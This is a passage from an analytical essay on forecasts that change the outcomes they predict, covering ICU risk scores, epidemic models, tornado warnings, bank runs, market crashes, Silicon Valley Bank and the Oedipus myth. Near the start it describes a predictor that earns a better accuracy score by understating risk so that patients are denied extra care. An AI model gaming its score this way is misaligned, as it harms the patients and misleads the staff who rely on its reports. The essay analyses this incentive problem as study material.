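| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

A forecast of 70%, for example, has an error of 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49, or 0.13. The forecast is 20 percentage points too low, but any other forecast scores worse. Because 70% is also the highest forecast that does not lead to extra care, nine in ten of these patients die, instead of the two in ten who would have died with extra care.

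Multiplying out the formula gives *p*² + *r*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is above one-half, the second term is negative, so a higher risk of death reduces the error. A forecast just below the 70% threshold leads to a 90% risk of death, while one just above it leads to a 20% risk, and the lower forecast scores much better. If the unit instead gave extra care to everyone above 30%, the forecaster would score best with a number just above that threshold, and the patients would get the care. The flood household also has a low threshold, and its best-scoring forecast is 10%, which overstates the remaining risk but gets the sandbags laid. The same reward therefore leads to protection for the house but leaves the patients without extra care, because the household's threshold is below one-half and the unit's is above it.

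The doctors would have prevented most of these deaths if they had heard the true figure, so their behaviour isn't evidence against the avoidance argument. The argument applies to disasters that someone announces, and it doesn't show that a forecaster will announce a preventable one.

Such a predictor could arise without anyone intending it. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce one. For example, a hospital that compares two products on past accuracy and buys the one with the lower error would choose the tool that predicted 70% over the one that predicted 90%, even though the second tool's warnings saved most of its patients.

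Asking for two conditional predictions doesn't automatically help either. The honest answers are 90% without extra care and 20% with it. But if the predictor's score depends only on the option the staff choose, it can get a better score by reporting 90% without extra care and something higher with it. The staff then withhold the care, and the predictor's expected error is 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would be with honest answers.

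The problem also arises with scoring rules other than squared error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, examined strictly proper scoring rules, under which honest forecasts earn the best expected score when forecasts don't influence events. In one of Chan's models, a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards one-half, as when a candidate's supporters hear that she is certain to win and stay at home. Chan proved that in this model no strictly proper rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, unless the event was certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely to begin with. With squared error, a forecaster who starts from a probability of 80% does best by announcing about 68%. Fining forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting brings the best forecast closer to the honest one, but never makes the two equal.

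### Epidemic projections in 2020

In the spring of 2020, projections of COVID-19 deaths reached the public at about the same time as news from crowded hospitals and government orders to stay at home. People met each other much less. To find out how much the projections contributed to this change, a researcher would need to know what people would have done given the same news and orders but no projections.

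*SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes a feedback loop that makes epidemics hard to forecast. Rising cases make people think the disease is riskier, so they change their behaviour, which reduces later cases. When a government then announces restrictions, the statistical relationships from earlier weeks stop holding, so a model trained on those weeks fails when officials most need it. The loop would exist even without published forecasts, because people also react to the cases themselves.

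Controlling for policy doesn't fully solve the problem, because governments read projections too. If ministers close schools because of a projection, the closure is one way the projection changed the outcome. An analysis that holds policy fixed can at most estimate the part of the effect that came through people's own decisions.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) holds policy fixed in this way. Its four-week forecasts start from 13 successive weeks between September and December 2020, a period that included a second national lockdown. For the first week of each forecast, a language model generates people's contacts from the hospital admissions known at the time. For later weeks, it uses the admissions the forecast projects, so the forecast already accounts for people becoming more careful as hospitals fill up. This resembles "5%,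 because you will lay sandbags", except that the simulated people react to admissions, not to a published forecast, so the exercise can't show how real people respond to projections.

Some evidence suggests that epidemic models are more accurate when they allow for behaviour. According to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), an analysis of death projections collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found better long-term accuracy among models that projected people's responses. Those models may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that including behaviour made the difference. Modellers also don't often check accuracy. In a 2024 review of COVID-19 models that included behaviour, only 25% of the studies compared their forecasts with what happened.

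*Epidemic Forecast Follies* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that some forecasting models were useful early in the pandemic but lost much of their predictive power once competing social pressures began to drive decisions. The paper's model is a deliberately simple tug of war between health measures and resistance to them. It has little connection to how the disease spread, so it illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

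Forecasters also made errors that successful prevention can't explain, such as failing to anticipate the rapid rise in COVID-19 cases at the start of the winter 2020 wave. When a projection of many deaths is followed by few, a critic could therefore conclude either that people heeded the warning or that the model was bad.

### Why a successful warning looks like a mistake

The flood household faces the same choice the next morning. It heard the 60% forecast, laid sandbags that evening, and woke up to a dry floor. Suppose it had thought beforehand that the forecaster was equally likely to be right about the river or to have invented the danger.

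If the forecaster was right, a floor behind sandbags had a 95% chance of staying dry. If there was never any danger, it was certain to stay dry. The dry floor is therefore almost no evidence against the forecaster, and the household should lower its trust only from 50% to 0.95/1.95, or about 49%. But people easily forget to account for their own precautions. A household that compares the dry floor with the announced 60% chance of flooding will think this result had only a 40% chance if the forecaster was right, and its trust will drop to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. After three such warnings, a household that accounts for its sandbags still trusts the forecaster at about 46%, while one that forgets them is down to 6%.

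The household could judge the warning better by looking for evidence of what would have happened without the sandbags. A muddy line halfway up the sandbags would show that the water came, and so would the ruined carpets of neighbours who stayed indoors. Such evidence gets scarcer as more people heed the warning. In the intensive care unit, if a predicted 90% risk of death brings extra care to every patient of this type, 80% of them will survive. Those survivors will all look like false alarms unless somebody knows how similar patients do without the extra care.

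### Tornado warnings and false alarms

If people mistake successful warnings for false alarms, it matters how they respond to false alarms. Researchers have studied this most closely for tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Sheltering in a basement doesn't stop a tornado, so these false alarms are ordinary forecasting errors, and anyone can check afterwards whether a tornado came.

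Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied how casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 varied with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Their regression controlled for other influences, such as a tornado's intensity and how far ahead the warning came. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries from a tornado. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

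The obvious explanation for these large effects is that people who have heard too many false alarms stop taking shelter. But a regression on casualties doesn't measure whether people took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the controls miss.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area. Each additional percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action. But the ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and about 65% of respondents rated their frequency at only one or two out of ten. It is unclear how the ratio could affect people's behavior if they don't notice it. Perhaps they learn from uneventful warnings without keeping count, or perhaps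 something else about these counties explains the pattern. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution in interpreting the results.

A later, larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect. It surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. On average, participants guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the ratio in their counties averaged almost 90%. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. When a warning proved false, participants mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself.

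This is a serious challenge to the casualty figures, but it doesn't overturn them. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, which limited how well the survey could compare high false-alarm ratios with low ones. The survey also relied on people's accounts of what they had done, so it left out anyone killed by a tornado. False alarms probably do some harm in some places, but how much is uncertain, and people don't stop listening as quickly as the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

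Forecasters still have to choose a threshold for issuing warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models flood warnings, notes that the thresholds in real warning systems make sense only if false alarms do make people respond less to warnings. Otherwise forecasters should presumably warn more often, since preparing for a flood that never comes does much less harm than a flooded house. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had instead raised their threshold for tornado warnings, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons defended the reduction in false alarms, but the 2009 study found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally. It concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in return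 for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

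## Selling before a predicted fall

A depositor who hears that her bank may fail can protect herself by taking her money out, which is as sensible as sheltering from a tornado in a basement. Sheltering has no effect on the tornado, but a withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash and makes it a little more likely to fail. If enough depositors withdraw their money, the bank fails, and they have made the forecast they all dreaded come true.

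The family and the depositor both take self-protective action, which shields the person who takes it from a predicted bad event, regardless of how it affects the event's likelihood. Such action can also be preventive. For example, vaccination protects the person vaccinated and slows the epidemic.

The slope of the response function *R* depends on how people's actions affect the event. A more alarming forecast usually makes more people act. If their actions help prevent the event, *R* slopes downwards. If they only take shelter, *R* is flat. If they withdraw their deposits, *R* slopes upwards. In that case the avoidance argument can fail, because the action that is best for each person does not prevent the outcome.

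A gloomy forecast can make a crash more likely and still be too high. Suppose a market has a 10% chance of crashing if nobody issues a warning, and a chance of 0.1 + 0.3*p* after a forecaster announces *p*. If she announces 60%, the chance rises only to 28%. The only correct announcement is about 14%. But if she announces 60% for 100 such markets, about 28 of them crash instead of 10, so her warnings cause about 18 of the 28 crashes even though her forecasts are far too high. A forecast of near-certain disaster can be correct only if people react much more strongly, as they do in a bank run.

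### A bank with a hundred depositors

Diamond and Dybvig introduced the standard model of a bank run in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). The model starts from the fact that depositors can take their money out at any time, but the bank has lent it to people who will repay much later, and it can't sell those loans quickly at a good price. Diamond (2007) explains this in simpler terms in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

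Imagine a bank with a hundred depositors who have put in $1 each. The bank has lent out the whole $100. If everyone waits a year, the borrowers repay $110 and each depositor gets $1.10. Anyone who withdraws today gets $1, but the bank has to sell loans at 70 cents on the dollar to raise the cash, so selling all of them would bring in only $70.

If *n* depositors withdraw today, the bank must sell loans with a face value of *n*/0.7 to pay them. The remaining loans earn 10%, and the depositors who waited share the proceeds. Each of them gets

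1.1 × (100 − *n*/0.7) / (100 − *n*)

for as long as the bank has any loans left. The table shows what one depositor can expect, depending on how many of the others withdraw.

| Others who withdraw | She withdraws | She waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 17 | $1.00 | $1.003 |
| 18 | $1.00 | $0.997 |
| 50 | $1.00 | $0.63 |
| 99 | $0.70 on average | $0 |

In the last row, a hundred people are queuing for $70. The first seventy get their dollar and the other thirty get nothing, so a random place in the queue is worth 70 cents.

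If a trusted forecaster announces that nobody will withdraw, each depositor sees that waiting pays ten cents more, so they all wait and the forecast is correct. If the forecaster announces that everybody will withdraw, each depositor expects 70 cents from withdrawing and nothing from waiting, so they all withdraw and that forecast is correct too. The depositors end up with $110 between them in the first case and $70 in the second, and every one of them would prefer the first.

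A depositor does better to withdraw once she expects just 18 of the others to do so. A forecast of 30 withdrawals would therefore be an underestimate, because it would prompt more than 30 depositors to withdraw.

Some depositors need their money early, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model banks exist partly to serve them. If ten of the hundred have an emergency, the other ninety still get $1.05 each by waiting. A run starts when depositors who don't need their money worry that others like them will withdraw. The bank may be solvent, meaning that its assets are worth more than it owes, but it is illiquid because it can't turn them into cash without a large loss. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* explains that paying depositors in full in the order they arrive gives an advantage to those who arrive first.

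Better information would not necessarily help. A depositor who has read the bank's accounts and knows that its loans are sound should still withdraw if she thinks that 18 of the others haven't read them. The household with the sandbags solved its problem by understanding how the forecast worked, but a depositor who fully understands bank runs will be among the first to withdraw.

The remedies change which choice is best for each depositor. If the bank announces that it will stop paying after 17 withdrawals, anyone who waits is sure of at least $1.003, so a depositor without an emergency has no reason to hurry. But if more than 17 people need cash, some of them won't be able to withdraw it. Deposit insurance avoids this problem. If the government promises every depositor at least a dollar, waiting is safe however many others withdraw, so nobody runs and the government never has to pay. Diamond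 and Dybvig showed that such insurance can, in some circumstances, do better than any contract a bank could offer by itself. In practice, though, insured depositors have little reason to care how riskily their bank lends.

### Merton's bank

Merton's 1948 essay illustrates a bank run with a parable set in 1932 about the flourishing Last National Bank. One Wednesday, its president, Cartwright Millingville, finds two dozen factory workers queuing at the counters, though their employers pay them on Saturdays. Depositors have heard that the bank is insolvent. More of them arrive to withdraw their savings while there are any left, and the bank fails by the end of the day.

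Merton held that the rumour was false when it started and that the depositors made it true. In the example with a hundred depositors, whether this is right depends on what the rumour claimed. "The bank's loans are bad" was false. "The bank will fail" was also false, as long as nobody acted on it. But "the bank could not pay all of us today" was true from the start, because the bank owed $100 and could raise only $70. Almost no bank could pay all its depositors in one day. A careful depositor could have spread that last claim without making any mistake, and it would still have emptied the bank.

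Merton thought that institutions could stop predictions from fulfilling themselves. He pointed out that bank failures in the United States had become much rarer after the government introduced deposit insurance, and that depositors no longer had grounds for panic. He didn't suggest that depositors had become calmer or better informed.

### Shareholders who all want to leave first

A predicted bear market, meaning a long and general fall in share prices, puts shareholders in a similar position. A woman owns 100 shares worth $50 each, and a well-known forecaster announces that they will soon fall by a fifth. If she sells now and the forecaster is right, she avoids losing $1,000. She sells, because her own sale is far too small to affect the price and keeping her shares would not prevent the fall. Every other holder who believes the forecast can reason the same way, and their combined sales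 lower the price.

Shareholders can't all avoid the loss by selling, because every share sold has a buyer. Selling early changes who bears the loss. As a group, the people who owned shares when the forecast came out would have done better if nobody had reacted.

But a fall in share prices does less damage than a bank run of the same size. When the bank sells its loans for $70, the depositors lose $40 they could have had by waiting. When a share falls from $50 to $40 and the company's profits stay the same, a holder who does nothing still owns the same slice of the same profits, and the buyers gain whatever the sellers lose. The loss spreads further only if the lower price changes something else, such as when the company can't raise money for a new factory, or when investors who borrowed to buy shares have to sell other things to repay their loans.

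The buyers also limit how far a forecast can fulfil itself. If the company earns $4 a share, those earnings are 8% of what a buyer pays at $50 and 10% at $40. The further the price falls without good reason, the better the bargain, so people who trust their own estimate of the company's profits will buy. Nothing similar happens in the bank, where a depositor who stays while 50 others leave gets 63 cents. A groundless forecast should therefore move share prices less, and for a shorter time, than it moves deposits. This assumes that somebody has the money and confidence to buy, which may not be true in a panic.

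A forecast of rising prices also needs enough people to act on it. On 15 October 1929 the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau" and that he expected them to be a good deal higher within months. According to Morningstar's *A lesson in humility in the face of AI disruption*, the Dow Jones average of leading American shares lost 13% on 28 October and another 12% the next day, and by 1932 the market was 89% below its peak. Hardly any shareholder would have disliked Fisher's prediction, and he backed it with borrowed money, but there were not enough buyers to make it true.

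Some sellers want the price to fall. A short seller borrows shares, sells them at, say, $50 each, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. If she buys them back at $40, she keeps the difference. A prediction of a fall is good news for her, so helping to bring it about is consistent with the avoidance argument. An ordinary holder can also come to want a fall. She dreads it while she owns her shares, but once she has sold them, a lower price costs her nothing, and it helps her if she plans to buy them back. The bear market is therefore an exception to the avoidance argument only to the extent that the sellers would rather the price had never been at risk of falling.

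### A fall in June that happens in May

A trusted forecast can also get the date of a fall wrong by making it happen early. Suppose that on 1 May a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that a share will fall from $50 to $40 in June. Anyone who believes this wants to sell in May, but nobody who believes it will pay $50 for something that will be worth $40 a few weeks later. The price therefore drops to about $40 straight away, perhaps with very little trading, and the predicted fall is over before June.

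If investors think the forecaster has an even chance of being right, the price falls to about $45 in May, leaving aside interest and any reward for taking risks. In June it falls further to $40 if the forecaster knew something real about the company. If there was nothing behind the forecast, the price instead rises back to $50 in June, the month in which the forecaster predicted a fall.

A more cautious forecast might still come true after people react to it. "The share will be worth about $40 at the end of June" can be correct whether the price falls in May or June, as long as it stays down. This gives forecasters a reason to predict price levels and avoid saying when the fall will happen, which also makes their forecasts harder to check. A dated forecast would also fail at the bank, because depositors who heard that a run was coming on Friday would withdraw their money on Thursday.

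### Levmore on market oracles

Very few forecasters can move a market. One who can is the American investor Warren Buffett, who has a long record of success and puts his own money behind his opinions. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the predictions of such an oracle can be self-fulfilling at first and then self-defeating.

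If the oracle buys a share at $30, his purchases and those of his imitators may push the price to $33, fulfilling his prediction that it would rise. Levmore says the imitators aren't foolish, because the oracle probably expected a gain of more than 10% and chose this company over many others. If the oracle was wrong about the company, its profits will eventually disappoint and the price will drop again, so the prediction may fulfil itself only for a while.

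Private equity firms, which buy or finance companies not listed on a stock exchange, are the more surprising case. Suppose the oracle announces that private equity is risky and overpriced. His followers withdraw their money, and the value of the firms falls, as he predicted. But the firms now have less to invest. If they can tell good prospects from bad ones, they drop the worst, and the return on their remaining investments rises. His announcement has then helped to produce good returns when he had predicted poor ones, and his reputation suffers.

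The same reasoning could apply to a crash. If a respected investor warns that companies have borrowed too much, the companies' shares fall and lenders become more careful. The companies then pay off some of their debt, which prevents the crash that the excessive borrowing would have caused. Shareholders who sell to protect themselves therefore also help prevent the crash, without intending to. The response function slopes upwards for this month's share prices and downwards for the chance of a crash two years later. So whether an uneasy shareholder makes things worse by selling depends partly on which event was forecast.

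In Levmore's private equity example, part of the rise in returns comes simply from the lower purchase price. An investment that pays $5 a year returns 5% to someone who buys it for $100 and 6.25% to someone who buys it for $80, even if nobody has chosen projects more carefully. That part of the gain goes to people who buy after the fall. Those who already owned private equity when the oracle made its prediction have still taken a loss, at least if they sold. Levmore offers reasoning but no data, and admits that this kind of theory is difficult to test because so many things change at once. He also expects the effect to fade as investors learn the pattern and race to sell and then to buy.

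### The Citrini scenario, February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026 a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI agents have replaced many office workers, who have stopped spending. Unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, described the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction". The label made little practical difference to readers who owned shares in the companies the essay named, because a plausible story about those companies' ruin was a reason to sell either way.

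Share prices fell the next day and recovered most of the loss the day after. Monday's index figures come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026), and the rest comes from Choe's *The AI love-hate trade roars* (2026).

| | Monday 23 February | Tuesday 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | +0.8% |
| Dow Jones | −1.7% | +0.8% |
| Nasdaq | −1.1% | +1.0% |
| IBM | −13.1% | +2.7% |

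Some of the companies in the essay did much worse than the indexes. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa at least 4%, according to The Edge Singapore. In ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), Heath Terry, who leads technology research at the bank Citi, described investors as trying to protect themselves. He said they could see where AI was heading, and "they want to get out of the way before it runs them over".

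There are other explanations for Monday's fall. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs the previous Friday, and on Saturday he announced a new 15% global tariff. At midday on Monday, CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* explained the fall without mentioning Citrini, although it quoted an analyst who thought worries about AI mattered more than the tariffs. The writer Nassim Taleb also warned that day of bankruptcies among software companies.

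The pattern of the losses counts against tariffs as the main cause. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) noted that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the scenario described, and a tax on imported goods gives investors no obvious reason to sell shares in companies like Visa. But the pattern doesn't show whether the cause was the essay or the general anxiety about AI, which had already hit software, trucking and financial companies in the weeks before. A better test would compare the companies in the essay with similar ones it left out. The economist Paul Krugman thought the essay may have played a role, but warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he compares the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which also contained no news and reached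 an audience that was already nervous.

Even if the essay caused all of Monday's fall, it made very little of its scenario come true. The S&P 500 fell 1%, whereas the scenario described a 38% fall two years later. By Tuesday evening the index had recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss. CME Group reported bargain-hunting in software shares, as one would expect if buyers thought prices had become too low, though good news about a deal between Meta and the chip maker AMD also helped. The scenario's central claim was about jobs, and selling Visa shares does almost nothing to make AI replace office workers, so the response function for that claim is close to flat.

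The essay's co-author, Alap Shah, said he had hoped to "galvanize folks a little bit". He seems to have wanted governments, technology companies and investors to take preventive action. Shareholders responded first because selling takes seconds, while planning for mass unemployment takes years. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities gave potential buyers a reason to buy. It argued in a report that the scenario was based on a misunderstanding of economics, and noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

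### The run on Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits from technology start-ups and their investors, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and hoped to raise more than $2 billion from new investors. Several venture capital firms advised the companies they had backed to move their money elsewhere. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank's shares lost 60% of their value. Customers had arranged to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, when regulators closed the bank. Over the two days, customers withdrew or tried to withdraw more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits.

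In many ways this resembled the Wednesday bank run Merton described, except that customers used their phones instead of queuing. Deposit insurance covered only the first $250,000 per customer, and more than nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were above that limit, so most of its customers were in the same position as the hundred depositors. A company that kept its payroll money there had little to gain by waiting, and if it did wait, it might have been unable to pay its staff the following week.

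The rival explanation is that Silicon Valley Bank was already ruined and its depositors noticed. At the end of 2022, the losses on its bonds, most of which it had not had to record, were about as large as its capital. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers for failing to handle basic risks and the Fed's own supervisors for not forcing them to. If so, the warnings were mostly correct before anyone acted on them.

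A comparison with other banks suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank, and about a tenth had less capital. Most of these banks did not fail. Silicon Valley Bank was more unusual in its reliance on uninsured deposits, whose owners had good reason to run. Only about 1% of American banks relied more heavily on such deposits.

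The example with a hundred depositors shows how losses and a run combine. If the loans would repay $102 instead of $110, the bank could still pay everyone who waits, but five withdrawals would be enough to make the others want to leave, instead of 18. Bad investments make a bank more vulnerable to a run long before they make it insolvent, so Silicon Valley Bank may have failed because of its losses and the run together.

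On Sunday 12 March the government promised to protect all of the bank's deposits, including those above the limit. The customers who had stayed got their money back along with those who had run. Nobody could have relied on that promise on Thursday, so it was reasonable to run.

### Do recession forecasts cause recessions?

Many people suspect that economists can cause a recession by predicting one. The usual reasoning, as Levmore gives it, is that if the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, businesses build fewer factories, which makes the recession more likely. Knowing about the effect doesn't stop it. A factory owner who thinks the forecast is groundless will still build less if she expects her customers to believe it, just as a depositor who knows from a bank's accounts that it is sound will still withdraw her money if she expects other depositors to withdraw theirs.

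Farmer and Bouchaud (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model an extreme case of this idea, in which the true chance of an event equals the average of everyone's beliefs about it. If everybody came to believe a forecast of 30%, the chance would be 30%. Any forecast that everyone believes is therefore correct, and the response function lies exactly on the diagonal. But market prices in the model can differ from the true chance because they give more weight to the beliefs of richer people. If nine people with $1 each put the chance at 20% and a tenth person with $11 puts it at 70%, the true chance is the plain average, 25%, while the market price implies 47.5%. A few wealthy pessimists could thus make a recession look much more likely than it is. The model assumes that belief drives the event, so it is not evidence that real recessions behave this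 way.

The best evidence is for the first step, in which a forecast changes people's plans. Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart (2020), in *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, randomly assigned Americans to see different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession, so any later difference between the groups came from the forecasts. People who saw the gloomier forecast became more pessimistic about the economy and their own prospects, and they adjusted their spending plans and their purchases of shares. Recession forecasts therefore do lead people to protect themselves in ways that could, in principle, bring a recession closer.

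The second step, from many people's caution to a recession, is much harder to study because no experiment can assign a forecast to a whole country. Forecasts and recessions go together partly because forecasters see the same falling orders and rising layoffs as everyone else. Some recipients also try to prevent the recession, as when a central bank cuts interest rates or a government spends more, so the response function for a whole economy could slope either way.

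Past recessions suggest that forecasts are seldom the main cause. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* and found that forecasters missed the depth of recessions by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Forecasts can't have caused recessions that nobody predicted. Some well-publicized forecasts of recession have also been wrong. In October 2022 a model run by Bloomberg's economists put the chance of an American recession within a year at 100%. Newspapers repeated the figure widely, yet the economy grew throughout 2023. Lower interest rates can't explain that growth, because the Federal Reserve kept raising rates until the summer of 2023.

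## Harm that one recipient brings about alone

Depositors in a bank run ruin the bank together, and none of them could have saved it alone. But a prediction can also lead one person into an outcome that she dislikes and could have prevented by herself. In such cases the avoidance argument has to fail somewhere other than premise 5, because a single recipient's best action rarely differs from the one that would prevent the outcome.

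### A forecast of zero profit

Stuart Armstrong imagines a company worth a million dollars that makes a hundred thousand dollars a year. The owner asks a very capable AI predictor how much profit to expect next year, and it predicts zero. The owner concludes that the predictor has foreseen some major problem and that his work is useless. He gives up and the company folds, so it makes no profit, as predicted.

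If the owner has lost heart, premise 2 fails. But he may be calm. Suppose he could close the company, get his million dollars back and invest it at 5%, earning $50,000 a year. If a hidden problem means the company will earn nothing however hard he works, he should close it. If the company is sound and would have gone on earning $100,000 a year, closing it costs him $50,000 a year. If he closes it, the forecast of zero comes true in both cases, so he can't tell from its accuracy which kind of company he owned.

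Premise 3 is false for the calm owner. The forecast was "the profit will be zero", and he took it to mean "the profit will be zero even if you carry on".

Whether that interpretation is reasonable depends on what he believes about the predictor. Suppose he initially thought there was a 5% chance of a hidden problem. If he believes the predictor announces $100,000 for every sound company, then an announcement of zero means there is a hidden problem, and he is right to close. If he believes it announces zero for half of all sound companies, because their owners will then close them, the chance of a hidden problem is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%. Staying open is then worth about $90,000 to him. He should close only if he thinks the predictor announces zero for fewer than one in nineteen sound companies.

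He could avoid this guesswork by going through the accounts and closing the company only if he finds the problem. An accurate predictor could then forecast zero only for a company in trouble, because he would keep a sound one open.

Even more easily, he could ask for a conditional prediction of the profit if he runs the company as he does now. If the answer is $100,000, he stays open. If it is zero, he should ask what goes wrong, since he may be able to fix it. In another version of Armstrong's example, the predictor announces a profit of $10 million, and the owner searches through his projects until he finds a huge gamble that could earn that much. He would have good reason to search just as carefully after bad news.

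The owner's mistake also appears in the "idle argument" about illness that Cicero describes in *de Fato*. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, the doctor can't help, so there is no point in seeing one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the visit to the doctor may be fated along with the recovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply "seems exactly right". In the same way, the predictor may have foreseen the zero profit only because it foresaw the closure.

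Chrysippus accepted that some events are "simple": they happen whatever anyone does, like the return of Halley's comet. Cicero's example, in his treatise on fate, is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example inapt, because the day of Socrates's death depends on what he does. A worried company owner can make the same mistake by treating his profits as fixed when they depend on what he does.

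### Oedipus and the road from Corinth

In *Oedipus Tyrannus*, by Sophocles, an oracle announces that Laius, the king of Thebes, will be killed by his own child. Laius pins his baby son's ankles together and has a servant abandon him on a mountain. The baby, Oedipus, survives and grows up in Corinth, believing that King Polybus is his father. After a drunk at a dinner casts doubt on this, Oedipus goes to Delphi to ask about his parents. The oracle doesn't answer, but tells him that he will kill his father and sleep with his mother. He resolves never to return to Corinth. On the road, an old man hits him over the head in a quarrel about the right of way, and Oedipus kills him. The old man is Laius, and Oedipus later marries his widow, Jocasta.

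Oedipus hates the predicted outcome and does what he expects to prevent it, so premise 2 holds. Premise 3 fails, because nobody has told him that his father isn't in Corinth. If the oracle had answered his question about who his parents were, he would have had no reason to run away from Polybus.

This assumes that the prophecy made a difference. Dodds (1966) stresses in *On Misunderstanding the 'Oedipus Rex'* that the oracle in Sophocles is unconditional and that "what an oracle predicts is bound to happen". If Oedipus would have killed Laius even without any prophecy, the response function is flat and the prophecy wasn't self-fulfilling. Dodds contrasts this with Aeschylus's version, in which the oracle made a conditional prediction that if Laius had a child, the child would kill him. Aeschylus's Laius knew exactly what to avoid and had a son anyway, so premise 3 held and premise 2 more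 likely failed.

Dodds doesn't think an unconditional oracle turns people into puppets, though. He quotes the historian A. W. Gomme, who compared the gods to someone who knows which team will win a football match, even though the result depends on how the players perform. On this view, a prophecy can be one of the causes of what it predicts. According to Cicero, the sceptical philosopher Carneades argued that not even Apollo could have foretold the killing, because nothing in nature was already bringing it about. But the prophecies supplied some of the missing causes. Without the first one, Laius would presumably have raised his son at home, and Oedipus would have recognised him on the road.

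The Oedipus story still depends on a lot of bad luck. If a thousand young men heard the same vague warning and left home, very few would happen to meet a father they didn't know on the road, let alone kill him. A forecaster with perfect foresight could pick out the one young man for whom the warning would come true, but only if one existed.

Other mistaken precautions don't depend on coincidence. Suppose an elderly woman has a 20% chance of a bad fall this winter if she keeps up her daily walk, and a 30% chance if she stays indoors and her legs get weaker. A forecast of 30% would frighten her into staying indoors, while a forecast of 20% wouldn't. Either forecast would be correct, but the higher one would leave her worse off because of the precaution she takes. If the forecaster instead says "30%, because you will stay indoors and get weaker", she goes for her walk and the forecast is wrong.

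A forecast can bring about the harm it predicts just by leaving out how that harm comes about, if the obvious precaution regularly makes things worse. When the precaution is normally harmless, like Oedipus's decision to leave Corinth, bad luck is needed as well.

Dodds considers the suggestion that a really prudent man in Oedipus's position would have avoided quarrels with older men and affairs with older women. "In real life I suppose he might", Dodds writes, but he rejects this as a criticism of Oedipus because Sophocles never raises the possibility. Such caution is good advice for real recipients. Staying away from Corinth protects Oedipus from killing his father only if Polybus is his father, whereas never killing anyone would protect him whoever his father is. Someone who doesn't know how a predicted harm will come about should look for precautions that protect against many of the ways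 it could happen.

### Alice, Bob and the rumours

The missing information can also be about another person. An online post, *Predictors as Agents*, describes two colleagues at an AI laboratory, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. Bob checks an AI system's predictions about Alice. If the system predicts that she will publicly denounce him, he takes this as confirmation of his suspicion and spreads rumours about her, and she then denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong about her and tries to make peace, and she then supports him.

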